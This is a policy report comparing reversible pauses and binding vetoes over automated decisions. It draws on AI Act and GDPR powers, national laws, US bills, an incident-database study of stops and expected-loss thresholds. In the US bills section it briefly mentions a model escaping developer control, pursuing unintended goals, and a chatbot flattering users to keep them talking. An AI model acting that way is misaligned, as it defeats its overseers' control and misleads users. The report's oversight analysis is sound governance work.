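# Reversible Pauses and Binding Vetoes in the Oversight of Automated Decisions

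## What it means to pause, veto or appeal an automated decision

Software now makes, or in practice settles, many decisions about individual people, such as whether a bank lends, a benefit continues or a platform closes an account. A regulator, court or board with authority to check these decisions may have the power to pause them, veto them, or both. A pause is a temporary hold that ends by itself or after a review unless someone acts to continue it. A binding veto is a refusal that stands until an authorized body overturns it. Separately, the person affected can usually appeal, which means asking someone to look at the decision again.

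A pause and a veto both keep a decision from taking effect at first, but they differ later. An invented example, used here and in what follows, helps show how. A city benefits office runs a model that scores 10,000 claims a month for signs that the claimant no longer qualifies. A nine-member board oversees the model, which can stop a payment when the score is high enough.

Suppose the board notices that the model has begun to stop far more payments to people with irregular wages. It cannot tell whether the model has developed a fault or has started to catch real overpayments. The board could pause the decision to stop one claimant's payments while somebody checks her wage slips, pause all such decisions, or forbid the model to stop payments at all. It could also do nothing and leave the matter to appeals.

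### Which decisions count, and who counts as overseeing them

In this report, an automated decision is a decision about a person, group or public service that software makes or settles in practice. The software may use AI or follow fixed rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, includes both kinds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

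Decisions that a person signs off are the difficult cases. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Where staff rely this heavily on a system's suggestions, the EDPS recommends that the organisation presume the decisions are automated and oversee the system accordingly. This is advice on good practice, and the EDPS expressly offers no interpretation of the law.

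The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion by interpreting the law in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit information company. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court held that a credit score is itself such a decision when it plays a "determining role" in whether a lender grants credit. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not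 have to explain the score to OQ and the lender would be unable to.

The same reasoning applies to the benefits office. If the city had a clerk review the model's score before each payment, and the clerk stopped the payment nearly every time the score was high, the score would still decide the outcome. A board with authority over only the clerks would not oversee the model that produces that score. It is less clear how often a clerk would have to disagree with the score for this to change, since the Court put no percentage on "determining".

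An oversight body is a regulator, board, court, panel or internal unit with authority to check automated decisions that someone else makes. Many bodies that look like oversight bodies lack that authority. When Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

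Overseers need more than formal authority to stop an automated system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also covers whether they have the skill and willingness to intervene, whether they understand the situation correctly, and whether any available intervention addresses the risk at hand. A board that can vote for a pause has little practical power to stop a model if nobody on call knows how to switch it off.

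### One case or every case

Oversight measures can hold or block a single decision (case-level) or every decision a system makes (system-level). Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, covers the two in separate points. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output in a particular situation. They must also be able to interrupt the system itself, by a stop button or similar means, so that it halts in a safe state.

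An override here means replacing the system's output with a different decision, and it always applies to a single case. Pauses and vetoes can apply to one case or to all cases. If the benefits board delays one payment stop, it affects one household and needs only a doubt about one file. If it delays all stops for a month, it affects everyone whose payment the model would have stopped out of 10,000 scored claims, including people whose payments it would have stopped correctly.

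A system-level hold can also affect more people than whoever orders it expects, because its reach depends on which cases the software can separate. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The benefits board could face the same problem if the office's software cannot pick out claimants with irregular wages, since a pause meant for that group would then apply to every claimant.

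An appeal normally concerns a single case, and the affected person starts it. Where the GDPR allows a fully automated decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, Article 22 gives that person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Where national law authorises the decision instead, that law must provide its own safeguards, which the Court of Justice has read as including the same three rights.

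An appeal does not by itself pause the contested decision. Whether the decision waits for the outcome depends on a separate legal rule, known as suspensive effect. The rule matters because appeals can take years. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse in October 2018, and it rejected her complaint in June 2020. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, more than five years after the complaint, and even then it only answered a question of law for the German court to apply.

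### What happens if nobody acts

The main difference between a pause and a veto is that a pause ends on its own, while a veto stays in force until somebody with the authority to lift it does so. Suppose the benefits board turns off the model on the first of the month, then does nothing more because two members fall ill and the next meeting lacks a quorum. If the board called a thirty-day pause, the model starts stopping payments again on the thirty-first day. If it issued a veto, the model stays off.

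A tied vote has the same effect as if the board had not voted. If one of the nine members is absent and the other eight split four to four on a motion to extend the pause, the pause ends. The same split of opinion on a motion to lift the veto leaves the veto in place, assuming the board may lift its own veto.

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes three automatically expiring holds on algorithms that help run buildings, power and transport. A duty engineer may stop an algorithm for four hours, a designated municipal controller may pause it for up to seventy-two hours, and a civic board with community members may hold it for up to thirty days.

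Other holds are harder to classify. An order to stop "until the review is complete" sounds like a pause, but if nothing forces the review to finish, it works as a veto, however short the hold turns out to be. The hold on Anthropic's models is an example. Access came back in stages, and the public model returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, but this was after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had worried the government. The order is unpublished, so it may have had an expiry date, but Perez reports none. On that account, the episode looks more like a quickly lifted veto than a pause.

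Three further differences follow from the rule about silence.

| | Pause | Binding veto |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Has a limit from the start | Open-ended |
| Who must justify the next step | Whoever wants the hold to continue | Whoever wants the decision to go ahead |
| Cost of a mistake | A false stop costs a limited delay; a harmful decision may resume by default | A false stop keeps costing until someone overturns it; a harmful decision stays blocked |

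Overseers can err by stopping a sound system (a false stop) or by letting a harmful one run (a missed stop). If the model is sound, a mistaken pause deprives the city of thirty days of its work, while a mistaken veto deprives the city of the model until someone reopens the question. If the model is faulty, the veto is safer, because a pause may expire before anyone finds the fault. The pause is therefore not always the more cautious option, and how much evidence each power should require depends on how much harm false and missed stops would do.

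### An older version of the same choice

Constitutions have long had to settle what silence means. Under some of them a bill that the president leaves unsigned dies, and under others it becomes law. They also distinguish an absolute veto, which nobody can override, from a suspensive veto, which can delay a measure for a fixed time but cannot defeat it. (A binding veto as defined above need not be absolute, since a court or legislature may have the power to overturn it.)

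The British House of Lords has held both a veto and a power to delay. Before 1911, the unelected Lords could veto a bill that the elected House of Commons had passed. They used that power against the 1909 budget, and the dispute led to the Parliament Act 1911. According to the UK Parliament's summary, the Act replaced the veto with a power to delay a bill by up to two years, or about a month for a money bill, which deals only with taxes and public spending. The Parliament Act 1949 cut the two years to one. The Lords kept an absolute veto only over bills to prolong the life of a Parliament, which would let the Commons postpone its own election.

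The Institute for Government's explainer *The Parliament Acts* describes the principle behind the change: the Lords may ask the Commons to think again, but the elected chamber should get its way in the end. In practice the delay for an ordinary bill is at least thirteen months. Only seven bills, including the 1949 Act itself, have become law by this route over the Lords' objection. That count probably understates the effect of the Acts. The Hansard Society's guide *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024) notes that the Lords often back down early because they know the Commons can bypass them, though nobody can say how often this has happened.

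The two delays differ in what happens if nobody acts. If the Lords do nothing about a money bill for a month, it goes to the monarch for assent unless the Commons directs otherwise, so this delay is a pause in the strict sense. For other bills, the 1911 Act treats the Lords' failure to pass a bill as a rejection. The Commons must then pass the bill again in the next session, with a year between its early debate in the first session and its final passage in the second. If the Commons does nothing, the bill dies, but if the Commons persists, the Lords cannot stop it.

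A bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales passed the Commons in 2025 with a majority of 23. It ran out of time in the Lords in April 2026 after peers proposed more than 1,200 amendments, over 800 of them proposed or sponsored by just seven peers, according to LBC's *Over 100 peers say Lords 'failed' on assisted dying*. Supporters were confident that the Parliament Acts would let them override the Lords if the Commons passed the bill again. On 11 September, however, the Commons rejected an almost identical bill by 286 votes to 270, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026).

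The suspensive veto may have worked as intended here, since the Commons thought again and changed its mind, or a small group of peers may have defeated a bill they had no right to defeat. The votes don't show which reading is correct, and other things had changed in the meantime, including the prime minister. The narrower lesson for someone designing a stopping power is that a hold that requires a new decision to restart the process is considerably stronger than one of the same length that runs out on its own, even if the rules call both delays.

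### Two meanings of "reversible"

People often describe a pause as reversible, which may mean that someone can lift it or that someone can undo the effects it had while it lasted. Bergen draws a related distinction in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (2017), where a technology is reversible only if society can stop developing and deploying it and can also undo its undesirable outcomes, such as the waste that remains after a country closes its reactors.

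A pause is reversible in that it can be lifted, but its effects may be permanent. The outcome depends on the fallback, the rule that applies while a decision is on hold. Suppose the benefits board pauses the whole scoring system, and the office pays nobody whose claim is still waiting for a score. Thirty days later, the board lifts the pause and the office pays all arrears in full. A claimant who lost her flat in the third week receives the money but does not get the flat back. If the office had instead kept paying everyone during the pause, the lasting damage would fall mostly on the city, which would have to recover money from people who were not entitled to it and may have spent it.

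Reversibility in this second sense is a matter of degree. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, ties it to how long the effects last, the cost of revoking the action, which changes over time, and how well a substitute replaces what was lost. Back pay is a good substitute for a payment delayed by three days. It is a worse one after a month, when the claimant has borrowed at high interest to cover the gap, and it hardly makes up for a lost tenancy. Reversibility also depends on whose position is considered, because the city's accounts may balance again long before the claimant's do.

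A veto can therefore do less lasting harm than a pause. If the board vetoes a planned extension of the model to housing claims and the city council overturns the veto two months later, the office starts a new service two months late, but a ten-day pause in payments at the end of the month can cause somebody to lose their home.

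## Checking which stopping powers the law already gives, and how often they are used

Before designing a new pause or veto, it helps to know who can already stop the system. If the city in the running example were in the EU, this would include the person who watches the benefits model, the office that uses it, the company that supplied it and at least two regulators. Many of their powers have names that suggest a short hold, such as "suspend" or "provisional", but few have an end date, so the system usually stays off unless someone acts.

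### The EU's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including public authorities' use of AI to grant, reduce or revoke benefits, so the benefits model would qualify.

The person overseeing the model has the most immediate powers: the override in Article 14(4)(d) and the stop button in Article 14(4)(e). Article 14 doesn't limit how long a stopped system stays off or assign anyone to restart it. Both provisions oblige the supplier to build the system so that the overseer can use these powers but, as Perez points out, no public authority has the power to press the stop button.

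Under the Act, the office is a deployer, an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. It can turn off its own software without permission, but Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use if it has reason to think that the model may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Perez objects that the office judges for itself whether it has such a reason, and that the duty gives it no independent means of finding the risks. A board like the one in the example could partly fill that gap, since it can study payment records that the supplier may never see.

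Under Article 79, when a system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, the market surveillance authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most fifteen working days. This deadline limits the operator's time to respond, not the length of a halt, and the model may go on stopping payments in the meantime. The authority itself prohibits, restricts or recalls the system only if the operator fails to act adequately. A recall can apply to a model already in use, because the Act's definition of recall includes disabling a system. The Act calls the authority's own measures provisional, but they are deemed justified and stay in place if neither the Commission nor another country's authority objects within three months.

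Article 83 covers formal failures, such as missing technical documentation. Article 82 applies when a high-risk system follows every rule but is still dangerous, which could well be true of the benefits model. The authority must then require the operator to remove the risk, and may set a deadline.

The European Commission holds a separate power over general-purpose models, the large models on which many other products run. Under Article 93(1)(c), it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the benefits software ran on that model, the office could lose its system because of a request made to the model's provider.

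Some of these powers do not apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Perez dates the authorities' powers under Articles 82 and 83 from 2 August 2026. Given those dates, a regulator can already act against a system that breaks the rules, but the main rules that the benefits model would have to follow do not bind anyone until December 2027.

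Even then, the Act will leave gaps. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that most AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The stop-button requirement and the deployer's duty to suspend do not apply to agents outside the high-risk category. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act relies on intermittent checks, which do not equip regulators to intervene while an agent is acting.

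### Data protection law

The GDPR already applies to any processing of personal data, whatever the risk category of the software. Under Article 58(2)(f), a data protection authority can impose a temporary or definitive limit on processing, including a ban. The benefits model cannot score claimants without their data, so a ban on processing it would stop the model. The same authority can choose between a pause and a veto, which is unusual.

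National authorities must normally coordinate on cross-border cases. Article 66 lets one authority skip that procedure and act at once in exceptional circumstances, when people's rights need urgent protection. The authority's measures apply only in its own country and last at most three months. If it wants a final measure urgently, it can ask the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities sit together, for a quick opinion or binding decision. If the authority does nothing further, its measures lapse, so this is a pause in the strict sense.

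| Power in EU law | Who holds it | Time limit on the hold | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override, AI Act art. 14(4)(d) | Person overseeing the system | None; it settles one case | December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| Stop button, art. 14(4)(e) | Person overseeing the system | None | December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| Duty to suspend, art. 26(5) | Deployer | None | December 2027 for Annex III systems |
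| Restriction, withdrawal or recall, arts. 79–83 | Market surveillance authority | None | August 2026 |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model, art. 93(1)(c) | European Commission | None | August 2026 |
| Limit or ban on processing, GDPR art. 58(2)(f) | Data protection authority | The authority chooses | May 2018 |
| Urgent measures, GDPR art. 66 | Data protection authority | Three months | May 2018 |

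An authority can also leave the system running and punish its operator. National Law Review describes a fine against an online platform whose software deactivated accounts that people used to earn money, for suspected fraud or low ratings. No human assessed the cases, and 171 people had complained. A fine gives the company a reason to change, but does not by itself reopen an account or prevent another deactivation.

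Regulators can sometimes get a company to stop just by asking. In late October 2026, an AI agent called Grok Bot began collecting third-party data to train AI models for the platform X. Third-party data is personal information about someone that two other parties share, such as a holiday photo that a person sends to a friend who uses the agent. The Irish Data Protection Commission asked X to stop processing this data, and X confirmed that it had stopped, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X model training on data from AI agent*, which summarises a Politico Europe report. The regulator was still discussing with X what had happened and what to do next.

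A request is quick because the regulator does not have to draft an order or prove a breach, and X may have agreed partly because the regulator could have imposed a ban. But UA.News reports no deadline, no condition for restarting and no GDPR article as the basis for the request, so an outsider cannot tell whether X could resume if the regulator did nothing more. The halt also applied to training models rather than to decisions about individual people, so it shows how a regulator can obtain a pause but leaves open how well a pause would work for decisions about benefits, for example.

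### Vietnam and Korea

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, assigns stopping duties more completely than any other national law Perez examined. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The responsible state agency can also require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment "when necessary". Unlike an EU market authority under Article 79, it can do this without waiting for the company to fail first. The law does not define how long a "temporary" suspension can last.

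Under the transitional rules, systems already running when the law took effect have twelve months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance. During that time the agency can ask for their suspension or termination if it determines that they risk serious harm. Its ordinary power to do so requires a serious incident, so in this respect an old system is easier to stop in advance than a new one.

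One of Korea's two relevant laws, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to someone's life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build in an emergency shutdown, so an agency might ask for one that the system cannot perform. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the central government, with no dedicated institution behind it, would work in an emergency. A wrongly stopped benefit would rarely meet the law's threshold of imminent physical harm.

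The newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties. The minister must investigate first. The order applies only to the breach, so a company that can fix it while the system runs does not have to stop the system.

### The United States

Congress has passed no law for stopping AI systems. Executive Order 14,409, signed in June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval. When the government wanted to hold back two of Anthropic's models that month, it used export controls. At the state level, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety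 incidents, but neither gives anyone the authority to interrupt the model.

Several proposals would change this, but they all concern the largest AI models, so they would affect a benefits office only if its software used one.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI company to do anything from suspending one account to shutting a system down. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. Companies that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

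First, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Some of these are disasters, such as unintended behaviour that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Others require no damage, including any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues, outside testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this definition might cover a chatbot that has learned to flatter customers to keep them talking. The main safeguard is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

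The bill sets no time limit on an order. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Because the halt continues at every stage if no one acts, an order to "suspend" a system under this bill would be a binding veto in the sense used here.

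Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed in October 2026, has the opposite default, since a model would presumably stay in use until a judge ruled. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and that risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The draft is broader than the AI Kill Switch Act in one respect, since it would allow a halt before anything had gone wrong.

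The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to the draft in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. One critic, Nathan Calvin, objected that the government would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the draft tells the court to weigh the harm to the developer but lists nothing to weigh against it. He also read the draft as stopping states from enforcing their own suspensions. If so, it would remove some stopping powers while creating another. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, agreed that the draft's emergency power was weaker than that of the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, but he gave a reason to want it weaker, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a broader power. Anthropic had some grounds for that worry, because the government had disclosed no specific national-security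 finding to justify the halt in June.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

None of these proposals had become law by mid-October 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act had gone to a House subcommittee. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August a member of Congress was still pressing for a September markup of the FRONTIER Act, where a committee would amend the bill and vote on it. Anthropic promised to revisit the risk thresholds, the approach to blocking models and the override of state laws in its draft bill, but had not produced a final text by 22 October, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта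 об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов по безопасности* (2026). In Semafor's view, only a bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still preparing had a chance of passing before 2027. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### How many AI laws contain a stopping power

Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding stop requirement, which can be a public power to order a halt, a private duty to halt or an obligation to build the ability to halt into the system. The seven are the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's law, the two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act.

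Only the EU's Act, Vietnam's law and Korea's older law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The Chinese measures let regulators suspend a service, generally after the company has refused to correct a violation. The Californian law is narrower still. If a customer modifies an AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours of finding out, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

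These powers may be less rare than seven out of forty suggests. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and none of them requires a stop. Counting them as one entry would make it seven out of twenty-eight. Perez also left out laws that regulate an older activity in which people now use AI, and the GDPR is not on the list either. Texas, for example, can suspend the authorisation of a self-driving vehicle that is not in safe condition. Another Texas law bars firms that review medical care for insurers from letting an automated system make all or part of a decision to refuse care. Someone checking the powers over a benefits model should therefore look at social security and administrative law before concluding that nobody can stop it.

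### How often anyone stops a harmful system

A stopping power may exist but go unused. Perez studied how often this happens using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses from 2003 to 2026. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded 1,400 incidents under the same written instructions. The coding covered whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez excluded 187 incidents on the first criterion, leaving 1,213.

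Where the models disagreed, Perez decided some cases personally and applied fixed rules to others. Perez resolved any remaining doubt against the article's thesis that stops are rare, so an incident counted as stopped even if only one of the two models had found a stop. Perez registered this procedure after previewing the disagreements in 200 incidents but before applying it to the full set.

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 break down as follows.

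| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company or organisation responsible for it | 76 |
| An agency or executive order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Built-in stops, which are the closest to a kill switch, were the least common kind. Agencies and courts together accounted for 99 stops, and some of the best-known used powers much older than any AI law. US aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after its flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes, and California's motor vehicle department suspended a company's driverless testing permit in 2021. The stops are categorized by who stopped the system, not by how long the stop lasted, so the categories can't show whether pauses or vetoes are more common.

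In 340 of the 972 incidents where no stop was used, one was available. In the other 632, a stop was possible but did not exist. Of these, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for a stop, and 126 lacked the technology. Authority was what was missing in 92% of these 632 cases when the harm was economic, but in only 20% when it was physical. The benefits model looks like the economic cases, since turning it off is technically simple and the difficulty is who has the authority to require it.

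The finding that most harmful systems kept running seems fairly robust for the incidents in the database. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, 83% had no stop. But the database holds only reported incidents, and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to be reported. So people may stop more than 20% of all faulty systems.

What counts as a stop also matters. Under the coding rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count, so Perez excludes a shopping mall that docked its security robots within days of one hitting a child. But the study counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and it is hard to see why it treats the two cases differently.

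The reasons for missing stops are less certain. Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for whether a stop was possible. The models gave the same answer in 80% and 60% of incidents respectively, and kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Still, the models disagreed on 273 of the 972 incidents over whether a stop was available but unused or possible but absent. A company that could switch off its own system, but has no duty to, fits either description. Agreement did not guarantee accuracy either. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the answers for five.

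The figure of 506 depends heavily on how the study treats deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through platforms. Under the study's instructions, the lack of a way to stop this content counted as a legal gap, because the main things missing were a duty to remove it and a remedy that works across borders. According to the instructions, reliable screening before publication is also not technically feasible, so many of these gaps could equally be called technical.

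Perez tested part of this effect. One rule for resolving disagreements had settled 78 of the 506 cases, and reclassifying those as technical lowers the legal share from 80% to 68%. However, the models had often applied the convention themselves, and both cited it in 249 cases. Counting all 249 as technical would lower the legal share to about 41%, and excluding them would lower it to 67%. The 41% figure is pessimistic, because some of these cases would probably be legal gaps under any sensible rule. Harms from such content fall mainly in the informational, economic and societal categories, so the 92% for economic harms depends partly on the same convention and is weaker evidence about benefit systems than it first appears.

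## Deciding how much evidence a pause needs

Lawmakers who grant someone the power to stop an automated system rarely specify how much evidence that person needs. The EU's AI Act requires a stop button but, as Perez points out, does not specify what evidence should lead someone to press it. A board could wait until it was nearly certain of a fault, or it could stop the model whenever a member felt uneasy. The sensible threshold depends on how much harm would come from stopping the model wrongly and from wrongly letting it run, and it is usually much lower for a pause than for a veto.

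### The break-even points

Suppose the benefits model decides to stop a claimant's payments and the board suspects that the decision is wrong. Four quantities matter.

- p is the probability that the decision is wrong.
- H is the harm if a wrong decision goes ahead. Say it is €10,000, for a lost tenancy and the debts that follow.
- B is the benefit lost if the board blocks a sound decision for good. Say the claimant receives €100 a month too much, her claim has twenty months left to run, and the city will never recover the money. B is then €2,000.
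- d is the cost of delaying a sound decision. A one-month hold costs one more overpayment, or €100, because the city keeps paying while the decision is on hold.

The expected loss is pH if the board does nothing and (1 − p)B if it vetoes the decision, since a veto does damage only when the decision was sound. The veto has the lower expected loss when pH > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to p > B/(B + H). Here the threshold is 2,000/12,000, or 16.7%.

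If the board instead pauses the decision for a month, and a reviewer always finds out whether it was right, no wrong decision takes effect. The only expected loss is from delaying sound ones, (1 − p)d. The pause beats doing nothing when p > d/(d + H), which is 100/10,100, or 1.0%, compared with about one in six for the veto.

Suppose reviewers miss half the wrong decisions and wrongly block 5% of the sound ones. A wrong decision then costs €5,000 on average even after a pause. A sound one costs €100 in 95% of cases and €2,000 in the rest, which averages €195. Pausing is better than doing nothing when p exceeds 195/(195 + 5,000), or about 3.8%. The two kinds of error matter about equally, since either one alone would put the threshold near 2%.

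A board that can both pause and veto also has to compare the two. If the review is perfect, the pause is always the better choice, because both powers stop every wrong decision but a pause loses €100 on a sound one and a veto loses €2,000. With the flawed review, the veto becomes cheaper once p passes about 26.5%, because the errors that reviewers miss then cost more than the sound decisions a veto would block. The 16.7% figure is therefore the right test only for a board that cannot pause, or whose pause would achieve nothing.

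### How a long pause comes to need a veto's evidence

The threshold for a pause is low only because d is small. In the example, each extra month of delay costs another €100, so the threshold rises with the length of the hold, even if the review at the end is perfect.

| Length of hold | Cost of delaying a sound decision (d) | Pause worthwhile when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | €100 | 1.0% |
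| 6 months | €600 | 5.7% |
| 12 months | €1,200 | 10.7% |
| 20 months | €2,000 | 16.7% |

After twenty months the claim would have ended anyway, so d equals B and the thresholds for a pause and a veto are equal. A pause without an end date therefore needs as much evidence as a veto, and so does a one-month pause that the board keeps renewing while nobody examines the file.

Delay costs do not always rise this steadily. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A six-month pause costs a company as much as a permanent ban if the company does not survive it.

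A federal judge blocked that moratorium, partly because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The judge's objection applies to any system-level pause, because p has to describe the decisions that are on hold. If 10% of payment stops are wrong among people with irregular wages and almost none are wrong among everyone else, the 10% is a reason to hold only the first group's stops.

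### If somebody can repair the harm

The figures so far assume that nobody can undo H. If an appeal later restores 90% of what a wrongly stopped claimant lost, the lasting harm falls to €1,000. The chance of error needed to justify a pause with a perfect review then rises from 1.0% to 9.1%, and the chance needed to justify a veto rises from 16.7% to 66.7%. With the flawed review, a pause is justified only if the chance of error is at least 28%. A board that can rely on quick and generous correction should therefore let many more doubtful decisions take effect.

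The same adjustment applies on the other side. If the city could recover every overpayment, d and B would both shrink, and the board could pause on very little evidence.

Three further assumptions are easier to relax. The first is that the reviewer's time is free, but a review costing €20 would raise the 3.8% threshold only to about 4.1%. The second is that holding a wrong decision does no harm, which is true only because the city keeps paying in the meantime. The third is that a euro lost by the claimant counts the same as a euro lost by the city. Giving more weight to a poor household's losses would increase H and lower every threshold.

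### The value of waiting

Economists found a related result when studying whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, showed that an irreversible step has a hidden downside, because it gives up the chance to learn more first. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

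In the benefits example, if p is 10%, doing nothing costs €1,000 on average and a pause with a perfect review costs €90, so the chance to check first is worth €910. With the flawed review it is worth about €325. The whole benefit comes from what somebody learns during the pause, so if nobody looks at the file, the decision goes ahead a month later with the same 10% chance of being wrong, and the pause only adds €90 in costs.

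Arrow and Fisher's argument holds even for a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes, not risk. It is therefore a stronger basis for pausing than a general appeal to caution, but a narrower one, because it does not support a pause that will produce no information.

Irreversibility also does not always favour waiting. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible, as can the loss of the benefits it gives up. When a pause leaves claimants unpaid, as in the earlier example where a claimant lost her flat, there are permanent losses on both sides of the comparison.

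### The same trade-off in court

Judges face a similar choice when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that binds a party until the trial. They must decide before hearing all the evidence, and either answer may do damage that the final judgment cannot repair. John Leubsdorf argued in 1978 that they should minimise the expected harm from such mistakes. Judge Posner (1986) turned the idea into a formula in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*. Under it, a court grants the injunction only if P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd, where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if it grants the injunction.

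This is the break-even calculation above, with Hp in place of H and Hd in place of B or d. If the two harms are equal, the plaintiff needs a better than even chance of winning. If the plaintiff stands to lose a hundred times as much as the defendant, a 1% chance is enough.

The case concerned a supplier of surgical staplers that had cut off its distributor. The trial judge ordered the supplier to honour the contract for the time being, and the appeals court upheld the order. The distributor's losses were irreparable mainly because the supplier was close to insolvency and might never pay damages. The distributor had to post a $5 million bond to cover the supplier's losses if the injunction proved mistaken, which reduced Hd. A benefits office could similarly guarantee full arrears, interest and the cost of any emergency loan. This would lower H and so raise the evidence needed for a pause,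 but it would not help a claimant who had already lost her home.

Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, argues that the formula leaves out the gains a mistaken order can give somebody that no court will take back. Suppose the company that supplies the benefits model earns a fee for each payment it stops and keeps the fee even when the stop was wrong. The claimant's loss already counts in H. On Lichtman's view, the fee should count too, because it rewards the company for stopping too many payments.

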